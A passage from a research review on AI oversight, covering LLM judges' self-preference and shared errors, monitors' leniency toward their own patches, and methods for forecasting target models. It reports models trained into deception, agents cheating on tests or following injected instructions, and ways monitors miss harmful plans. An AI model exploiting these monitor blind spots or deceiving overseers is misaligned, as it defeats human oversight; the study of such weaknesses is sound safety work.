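The effect mostly carried over to reworded versions of the scene. In a treasure hunt, deception disappeared in the two larger models but stayed above 99% in Mistral. All these scenes resemble the training prompts, in which recommending a room to oneself means naming the one with the valuable object. The training may therefore have taught the models to name that room in this kind of story rather than to be honest in general.

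An overseer trained in this way would plausibly project more, though this is untested. If it came to represent a target more as it represents itself, its forecasts of the target should move towards its own behaviour. An overseer that had become honest might then expect honesty from a target that was about to lie.

One of Carauleanu and colleagues' tests partly addresses this. The model and Bob see the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. After training, Mistral and Gemma were still right every time, while CalmeRys fell from 100% to 95.2%. The models could still tell Bob's knowledge from their own when the difference was stated in the story. An overseer's prompt seldom includes how the target's habits differ from the overseer's, so projection could increase in oversight without affecting this test. Researchers could check by measuring *b*₁ before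 and after the training. The second measurement should use the overseer's new behaviour, because the training changes that too.

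## Do AI judges go easy on themselves and on models like them?

An overseer that judges finished work by first attempting the task itself will approve any mistake it would also have made. How much this matters depends on how many mistakes it shares with the target.

Suppose a judge and a target each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge approves an answer only if it matches its own. If the two models never give the same wrong answer, the judge rejects all 20 of the target's mistakes, along with some correct answers to questions the judge itself gets wrong. If they make the same 20 mistakes, the judge approves all 100 answers and catches no errors, even though it answers just as many questions correctly as in the first case.

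### Agreement beyond accuracy

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

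CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one question it is Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*), summed over the options *o*, and the researchers average this over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. With *n* options per question, it is

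expected = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*n* − 1)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term covers questions that both get right. The second covers questions that both get wrong, where unrelated models would pick the same wrong option one time in *n* − 1.

For example, two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions should agree 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. For two models that are 50% accurate, chance agreement is 33%, so the same 80% gives a CAPA of 0.70. The weaker pair is more alike because much of its agreement must come from shared mistakes. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less.

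### Judges favour models that make similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions from many subjects. Each judged model answered every question twice, once with a list of options and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA and gave the free-text answers to the judges, which marked them right or wrong without an answer key.

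Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects quality, because a capable judge tends to resemble other capable models. When the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice version, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama got 51% right on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

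Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on its own beliefs about the answer, so it should favour models that share its false beliefs. The study doesn't show that judges favour similar models for any reason beyond this, nor does it prove that similarity causes the higher marks. To test for causation, researchers would have to make a model less like the judge without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues note that nobody has a good way to do this.

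They also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from other data. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

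Faulty answer keys could produce some of this trend. If the key is wrong, accurate models are all marked wrong for the same answer, and such questions make up a growing share of errors as models improve. Forecasts of real events avoid this problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while errors by human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

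A correlation this high undermines the usual remedy of asking several judges. If three judges' errors are equally large and correlate at *r*, averaging their scores leaves (1 + 2*r*)/3 of one judge's error variance. Averaging therefore removes 53% of the variance when *r* is 0.2, but only 15% when *r* is 0.77.

### Do judges prefer their own work because it is better?

If judges favour models like themselves, they should favour their own work most. Researchers had reported this self-preference before anyone measured similarity. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024). They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person, and asked each model to pick the better summary and, separately, the one it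 had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a fine-tuned model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They also swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2.

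*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggests instead that judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model can easily predict each successive word, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for it. Most of the open-weight judges tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, to about the same extent whether or not the judge had written them. GPT-4 had by far the largest self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Perplexities for GPT-4 were unavailable, so the familiarity explanation is untested on it.

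A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. On mathematical problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. We would expect the 86% if the judge solved the problem again and made the same mistake.

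We would also expect this from a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones on problems too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its vote for its own answer was not self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers to factual questions 35.5% of its vote on average, and other models' wrong answers 35.2%. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the figures were 54.1% and 34.1%, though from only 20 problems.

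Across 37,448 comparisons, the replacement test accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect even reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' inferior summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points more often than for their own inferior ones. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.)

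The 89.6% is still a problem for oversight, because a judge that is equally lenient towards everyone's wrong answers has no self-preference but misses just as many errors. The replacement answers could also contain the judge's own mistake, in which case the test subtracts any leniency that comes from sharing that mistake. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's and got similar but less precise results. The remaining 10.4% therefore probably comes from something other than the final answer, such as the wording or the reasoning.

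Some newer models show a much larger effect. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass certain tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass on 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, but on only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-5 rarely fails and its failures are harder to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own program. Other judges differed widely. Llama 4 Maverick was harder on itself than on others when grading medical conversations.

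Pombal and colleagues also tested whether nine open-weight judges were more lenient when they recognised their own work. When a judge recognised a program as its own, it overlooked failures 1.88 times as often as it did in unrelated models' programs. When it did not recognise its own program, it overlooked them 0.72 times as often. This supports Panickssery and colleagues, but the programs that a judge recognises are probably also the most typical of its style, so familiarity could produce the same difference. Results for recognised and unrecognised work also differed little on a second set of tasks, which tested instruction following.

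A medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), is harder to reconcile with the idea that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, but showing judges who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8% instead of increasing it. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own.

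### When the judge has just done the work

In all of these studies, the judge saw its earlier work in a new conversation. But coding agents often review their work in the conversation where they produced it, for example when a user asks, "Is that patch correct?" *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them more lenient. Ten models rated the correctness and security of code changes, and the risk of actions such as clicking links in emails or forwarding confidential documents.

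The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply.

For code correctness, Khullar and colleagues measured the probability that a judge would rate a random patch that passed the tests above a random one that failed. It was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings rose mostly for bad patches, the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

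The effect on safety judgements could be larger. Some patches contained security flaws because the agent had obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the code it was working on. In one setting, judges were five times as likely to approve these patches when the conversation implied that the judges had written them. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and at 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

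Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's commitment to past decisions. A similar commitment may explain why ratings of correctness were least reliable within a single turn. There, the rating directly follows the patch in the model's own output, and the reasoning behind the patch may still influence it. In the previous-turn format, the user's question separates the patch from the rating. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the same-turn format was not worse on every measure, since approval of insecure patches rose most in the previous-turn format. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

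Telling a judge outright that it had written a patch had much less effect, typically changing ratings by no more than half a point out of 10, or 5% of the scale's range. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly larger effect relative to its scale. Ten models each chose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200, then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.42 points higher (about 7% of the range) than those labelled as another model's, whoever had made them. Both effects are small next to the reversals from 9 or 10 to 0.

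Developers could easily overlook the bias because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples produced by other models or by people. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them in a previous turn, it scored 0.99 at separating good patches from bad ones, matching the baseline. GPT-5 scored 0.92 in that format when it rated the same kind of patch and had actually written it. A developer who chose an alarm threshold from the first test would expect the monitor to catch more bad patches than it would in use. Tests on other models' work can still reveal the effect. In the computer-use scenarios, judges were sometimes more lenient about actions they had not taken if the conversation implied that they had.

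### Forecasts without self-preference

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that models are too optimistic when they forecast the results of their own proposals, which is another bias an overseer might have. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs, and the researchers ran them. Those three models and two others predicted how each change would affect the program's score. The predictions of the best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results.

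To test for self-preference, the researchers compared each model's forecast for its own idea with the other four models' forecasts for the same idea, after adjusting for each model's general optimism. Models were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.08), where one standard deviation is the typical spread of results on a task, so any general bias was small.

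This result does not rule out shared errors. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it. If a model misjudged ideas in the same way when proposing them and when forecasting their results, it would be too optimistic about the ideas meant to help and too pessimistic about those meant to harm, and the two errors would cancel in the average. In one published example, models from two companies made the same mistake. GPT-6 Astra, asked to make a dog-breed classifier worse, proposed a much stronger penalty on large internal numbers. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

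### Telling the causes apart

A judge might be lenient for at least five reasons. It might recognise its own text, find the wording familiar, share the author's mistakes, try to stay consistent with its earlier turn, or simulate itself and approve whatever it would have done. The table shows where each reason should make the judge more lenient.

| Possible cause | Its own work in a new conversation | Another model's work with the same mistake | Its own work, moved from a new conversation into its own turn |
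|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising its own text | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Familiar wording | Yes | Only if the wording is similar | No |
| Shared mistakes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consistency with its earlier turn | No | No | Yes |
| Self-simulation | Yes | Yes | No |

Khullar and colleagues' experiment separates consistency from most of the other explanations. The patch has the same wording and mistakes wherever it appears, and the judge would be equally likely to write it, so familiarity, shared mistakes and self-simulation cannot explain why moving it changes the rating. Consistency may not fully explain the change either, since for code the effect mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch. The judge may go easy on a patch only when it recognises the work as its own, or at least finds it plausible that it wrote it.

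Goel and colleagues' results cannot be explained by judges recognising their own text, because judges also favoured similar models from other families. Familiar wording could still explain the results, since models that make the same mistakes may also write alike, and the researchers did not control for perplexity.

None of these experiments distinguishes shared mistakes from self-simulation, since the two have the same entries in every column of the table. Suppose a judge and a target both wrongly believe that a certain function sorts a list in place. The judge could check the target's faulty code against that belief and approve it, without working out what it would have written itself. Or it could write its own version in its reasoning, make the same mistake, and approve the target's code because the two match.

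A researcher could adapt the earlier fine-tuning test for forecasts to study judges. They would train a judge in an arbitrary habit, such as returning an empty list where most programs report an error, then check whether it graded other models' code with that habit higher than before. They would also have to confirm that the judge's stated views had not changed, and show it the habit in unfamiliar wording.

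In Chae and colleagues' story task, all ten models chose from the same 200 sentences, which removed most differences in wording. Their tastes were still recognisable, and a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A judge that rated selections by whether it would have made them itself should therefore have preferred its own. Without labels, seven of the ten did rate their own higher, but most judges also rated those models' selections highly. After the researchers controlled for this and excluded two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time on every criterion, the preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale. This is some evidence against self-simulation in judging. However, the judges rated originality and coherence, and no selection was right or wrong, so the result may not apply to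 a judge that has to solve a problem before it can grade the answer.

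## What improves an overseer's forecasts of a model unlike itself?

An overseer that expects a target to act as it would can go wrong because the two models differ in values, capability or information, or because the task is too long to simulate. In the example of the coding agent with failing tests, a target with different values would change tests that the overseer would leave alone. If the models differ in capability, the overseer may see an honest way to fix the code that the target cannot find, so only the target has a reason to cheat. If they differ in information, the overseer may know that the tests contradict the instructions while the target does not. Length is a problem because the target's session runs to several hundred commands, while the overseer simulates it with a short computation or a few paragraphs of reasoning.

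To close these gaps, the overseer needs evidence about the target or a better way to use the evidence it has. Better self-knowledge does not close any of them. The remedies below are mainly useful when the overseer cannot run the target.

### Asking the target to explain itself

A target's explanation of one answer may help an overseer to predict the next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much it helps. In one of its tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether he has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then sees another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features, and forecasts what the first model will say about him. It makes this forecast once knowing only the first model's answer and once after also reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

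gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, cutting their errors by about 35%. The reduction ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models tested, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, work, income, marketing and moral dilemmas.

Explanations helped weaker predictors most. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose by only about five points. With explanations, Qwen3-32B came close to the 79.4% that Gemini 3 Flash reached without them, so an explanation can make up for much of an overseer's weakness as a forecaster.

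Some of this improvement came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which too often expected a small change in the question to change the answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they made this mistake 17–39% of the time without an explanation and 12–20% of the time after reading one. Any sensible explanation might have this effect, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain from each kind of explanation.

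| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations improved forecasts more than substitutes from other models did, even when those models were stronger. But the substitutes gave about 90% of the benefit. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, where using the model's own explanations instead of substitutes added only about one correct forecast in a hundred.

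In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time there, while Sonnet 4.5's cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee who had more education and had worked there longer. All five predictors forecast the answer about this second employee correctly when given the explanation from the model they were predicting, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

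Explanations helped least on the questions where values mattered most, even though they could help to close a gap in values, since a target might state a priority that the overseer does not share. The average gain from explanations was 42.8% on questions about diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30%, so a predictor would have done better without its explanations.

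For the ten models examined more closely, all five predictors were wrong in 6–15% of cases after reading the model's explanation. These models had no obvious reason to hide how they decided, so the experiment does not show how useful explanations would be from a model that has such a reason because it intends to misbehave.

In this experiment, the overseer could have asked the target about the second patient with a single query, which would have been more reliable than any forecast. An explanation is more useful after an agent has done something surprising and the overseer wants to know what it would do in a similar situation that is unsafe to reproduce. The situations have to be similar because Qwen3-32B's explanations helped less as the second question became less similar to the first.

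### Learning what changes the target's behaviour

An overseer can also learn about a target from experiments that test whether editing a prompt changes the target's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* automates such experiments. The researchers run a target 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with users. Another model reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour and tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. A separate model then checks how well the results support the proposed cause.

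For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the parameters were renamed `a` and `b`, so the original names had apparently misled it. An overseer that can follow the arithmetic might not expect this mistake, and experiments like this can help it forecast a less capable model.

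The researchers turned the experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between makes the questions easier than those an overseer would meet in practice.

After training on 36,824 such questions about itself, Qwen3-8B became much better at answering new ones. It also improved on a different test, in which a user gives an opinion about a moral dispute and then asks for the model's view. The question was whether the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had made the difference and 9% of cases where it had not. Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations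 but had no special training, said yes in 67% and 12% of these cases, respectively.

A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, learned less from this kind of training. On the same test, it recognised 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer, while Opus 4.8 recognised 32%. On new questions from the automated experiments, both trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8. A strong overseer may therefore be able to forecast the effect of an edit just by reading the conversation carefully.

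An overseer can learn to predict a target model from the same data that trains the target to predict itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about themselves, and separately trained each on the same number of questions about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This helps oversight because a developer can train the overseer without the risk of changing the target's behaviour.

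The researchers also gave Opus 4.8 three tools for reading the target's activations. One answered questions about them, another described them in words, and a third listed the concepts they seemed to represent. None improved Opus 4.8's forecasts. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The descriptions included that connection in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

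Some descriptions of a model's activations misled the overseer. A user asked Gemma-3-27B what goals streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The description of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, so the overseer, Opus 4.8, concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would make no difference. But Gemma stopped looking up the channel when the default changed.

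The researchers point out that anyone who can run the target can edit the prompt and see what happens. They produced their training data this way, running the target ten times on each version of a prompt. Training the overseer is worthwhile only if it can apply what it learns to situations that nobody can run safely. The results on new kinds of conversation suggest that some of what it learns carries over. But the training questions were mostly about single responses, so they offer little help with predicting longer interactions.

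### Why the evidence on privileged access conflicts

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that models have privileged access to their reasons for an answer, while *Would this change your answer?* finds no sign of it. The two experiments gave outside models different opportunities to learn about the target. In the first, each outside model explained its own answer, not the target's reasoning. The two answers were the same, and the researchers used the outside model's explanation in place of the target's. An outside model could therefore do worse just because it had reached the same answer for different reasons. In the second, the outside model had learned from nearly 24,000 questions about the target.

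Both results can be right if the target's explanations contain real information about how it decides and an outside model can learn the same information from a long enough record. The first result also does not control for similarity.

The length of the record does not explain every conflicting result. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to explain their own and other models' behaviour, and found that a target explained itself better than other models did, even more capable ones. One test, which involved predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change the answer, used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same pair that showed no privileged access in the later study.

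*Would this change your answer?* suggests two possible reasons. The effect may be fragile, or a model may have to learn roughly how the target behaves before private information can improve its forecasts. That learning is quick with a single kind of hint, but 23,944 questions may not be enough for thousands of unrelated behaviours. If the second reason is right, self-prediction should gain an advantage as training data grows, which researchers could test.

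Another possible advantage of self-prediction is that a target's self-description might stay accurate when its behaviour changes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour described their current behaviour better than the earlier behaviour in their training data. An outside model that had learned the target's old behaviour would have no basis for this adjustment without new examples.

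An overseer with a long, recent record of the target's behavior probably loses little by ignoring the target's explanations. The explanations are more valuable when the record is short or the target has changed since it was made.

### Using the target's stated probabilities

An overseer may mispredict a target's decision because the target's beliefs about the facts differ from its own. The overseer can ask the target how likely something is and work out what the target will do if it acts on that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well this works.

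Nine models were given 500 cases in each of three settings. They judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a survey experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, and in the other thirteen it made a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

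Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision,

log odds of acting = *α* + *β* × (log odds of *z*)

where the log odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The values of *α* and *β* depend on the kind of decision, and together they determine the threshold, the degree of belief at which the model acts half the time. Smolin and Wilder estimated them from some of the cases and tested the predictions on others.

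For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A single probability stated by one of these models provided over 90% of the improvement over guessing that its full set of answers did. For example, if the full set ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would order about 86% correctly. The stated probability was much less informative for weak models.

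Suppose the target's instructions treat missing a case of kidney disease as *r* times as bad as testing a healthy patient. The target should then order a test when the probability of disease is above 1/(*r* + 1). If *r* is 4, the threshold is 20%. An overseer that estimates the probability at 10% would decide against a test and might predict that the target will too. If it is then told that the target's estimate is 25%, it should predict a test. Having the target's estimate makes up for differences between the two models in information or in ability to judge the case.

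The method can also reveal some of the difference in values between the overseer and the target, because the target's past decisions show the confidence threshold it actually uses. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, stayed close to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent problems depending on the wording, and often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. But all these decisions depended on whether something was true. The experiment does not show whether one number could predict how a model weighs honesty against passing its tests.

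To predict an agent in the middle of a task, an overseer should also ask that agent, or a copy with the same text in its context, instead of starting a new conversation, because the answer can depend on the reasoning already in the context. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning.

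Asking the target for a probability takes as much effort as asking it for a decision, so the overseer should ask for the decision when the answer is harmless. The probability is more useful when many possible decisions depend on it, or when the decision would have real consequences. The method also assumes that the target reports its beliefs honestly.

### Polling other models

An overseer can run several other models instead of simulating itself, and predict that the target will act as they do. In a project on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ho tested this on nine models that are now several generations old. Ho asked each model whether it would make statements such as "It's important to be kind to others", using 200 statements for each of nine traits, including agreeableness, appetite for risk and political views.

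Polling worked best within a model family. The highest correlation between two models' answers was 0.76, for two sizes of Google's Flan-T5. One GPT model's answers correlated only weakly with those of every other model, so polling would have predicted them poorly.

The target's own answers to similar statements were usually a better predictor than polling. Ho used software to represent each statement's meaning as a list of numbers, found the statements closest in meaning, and averaged the target's answers to them. This method beat polling for every model but one, even after Ho excluded the closest matches.

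When Ho put "Hitler mode:" before each question, many of the models answered so differently that their stored answers to the ordinary questions no longer predicted their behavior well. But most models' answers became more alike, because the prefix pushed them towards the same extremes. Polling may therefore help when the target faces an unusual situation missing from its record, provided the situation affects most models in the same way.

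How well a poll of other models predicts the target depends on the behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's more recent study, the correlation between the other models' average behaviour and the target's was 0.89 on the test that rewards wrong exam answers, but −0.09 on one of the tests of agents under pressure to break company policy. Polling cancels out the overseer's own quirks and any that the other models do not share. It does not correct for the difference in values when the target's values are unusual, which is often why someone wants to examine it.

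Polling also means running several models instead of one, so it makes sense only if the target is unavailable or unsafe to run. For example, an outside group might poll a developer's older models before it gets access to a new one. The forecast would miss any changes the developer had made since.

### Starting from oneself and correcting

An overseer could also keep self-simulation as a starting point and correct it while observing the target. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) built a small system, inspired by simulation theory, that works this way. Its agents are small neural networks that move around a 15-by-15 grid and learn from rewards, and the system includes no language model.

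One agent learned to collect food, and a copy of it became the observer. The observer then watched a second agent that had learned to go to an edge of the grid. A third object moved at random as a decoy. Nobody told the observer which object was the agent or what the agent was trying to do. During training, it adjusted its copy of the food-collecting agent to reduce this quantity:

loss = error in predicting what happens next + penalty for indecision + penalty for moving away from its starting point

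The last penalty makes the observer model the other agent as a variation on itself. The observer can keep its model of how moves change the grid while revising its estimate of the other agent's goals, which would account for a difference in values.

To test the observer, the researchers let it play the edge game using what it had inferred. After 35 episodes, it scored far better than random movement and approached the score of the agent it had watched. But they did not compare it with an observer that started from random settings, so the experiment does not show that starting from oneself helped. They also did not test an observer and target that differed more in design or task.

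The size of the last penalty matters. If it is too large, the observer will adjust too little, like the people in Epley and colleagues' experiments, who stopped at the first plausible answer. A language-model overseer would face the same choice if it combined its own behaviour with observations of the target. Suppose that it would cheat at a rate *s*, and the target has cheated in *k* of *n* runs. One standard way to combine them is

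forecast = (*k* + *ms*)/(*n* + *m*)

where *m* is the number of observed runs that the overseer's own rate counts for. If *s* is 4% and *m* is 10, and the target cheats in 5 of its first 10 runs, the forecast is 27%. If it cheats in 50 of 100, the forecast is about 46%. As in Dawes's argument, the overseer's own behaviour counts for less as observations accumulate. The overseer should also choose a small *m* if it has reason to think that the target is unlike it.

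This kind of correction cannot help until someone has observed the target acting. If the observations come from easy or short tasks, the correction also doesn't account for the difference in length. When the overseer can run the target on the task in question, it should do so many times and give the results more weight than its own rate.

### Reasoning for longer

An overseer might forecast a long task better by writing out how the task could unfold. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) partly tests this by showing a monitor the first steps of a plan and having it predict whether the plan will end in an unethical act.

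The test has 1,000 sequences of 5 to 10 steps from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. GPT-5-mini wrote them in pairs. Both sequences in a pair have the same official task, but one also serves a hidden aim. In a university admissions example, the steps include publishing the criteria, changing their weights and discussing applicants' fit with members of staff. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare for admitting candidates someone has already chosen. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

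The score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the monitor's warnings that are right, and recall is the share of harmful sequences that it flags. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half the sequences are harmful, so a monitor that flags every sequence has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. This gives it an F1 score of 0.667 even though it doesn't distinguish between sequences. The table compares versions of Qwen3 that answer directly with versions that reason first.

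| Model | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.667 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.510 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.727 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.796 | 0.588 |

All four models scored lower with reasoning. The smallest model's 0.667 is what it would get by flagging everything, so its decline does not mean that it lost any skill. The largest decline may not be due to reasoning alone, because for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B the researchers compared two separately trained versions of each model, which may differ in other ways.

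Reasoning seems to have lowered the scores mainly by making the models less likely to give a warning. Qwen3-30B missed 27% of harmful sequences when it answered directly and 52% when it reasoned first. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 32% and 45%, but its warnings also became more reliable. If 8% of sequences were harmful, 45% of its warnings would be right without reasoning and 83% with it. That could be a good tradeoff for a monitor that reviews mostly harmless work.

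The researchers had GPT-5-mini sort the written reasoning from missed cases by the kind of mistake. In most cases, the monitor either trusted a procedure because it looked official or judged each step separately and overlooked the pattern. Self-simulation could produce the same mistakes, since an overseer without the hidden aim can easily think of an innocent reason to take each step itself. But nobody tested whether the monitors were simulating themselves. The analysis covers only monitors that wrote out their reasoning, so it cannot show whether those that answered directly made the same mistakes.

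Reasoning brought the models' estimates of risk closer to people's. The researchers had each model predict an agent's next step ten times, counted how often it predicted a harmful step, and compared that frequency with human ratings of how likely harm was. On a measure where 0 is perfect agreement, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.68 to 0.36 with reasoning, and Qwen3-30B from 0.43 to 0.25. When the researchers asked the models for a rating directly, reasoning still helped Qwen3-8B but made no difference to Qwen3-30B.

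These results suggest that reasoning may have changed how much evidence the models required before giving a warning, without making them worse at judging risk. If so, a developer could ask the monitor for a probability and set the warning threshold separately. A score that doesn't depend on the threshold would show whether this explanation is correct.

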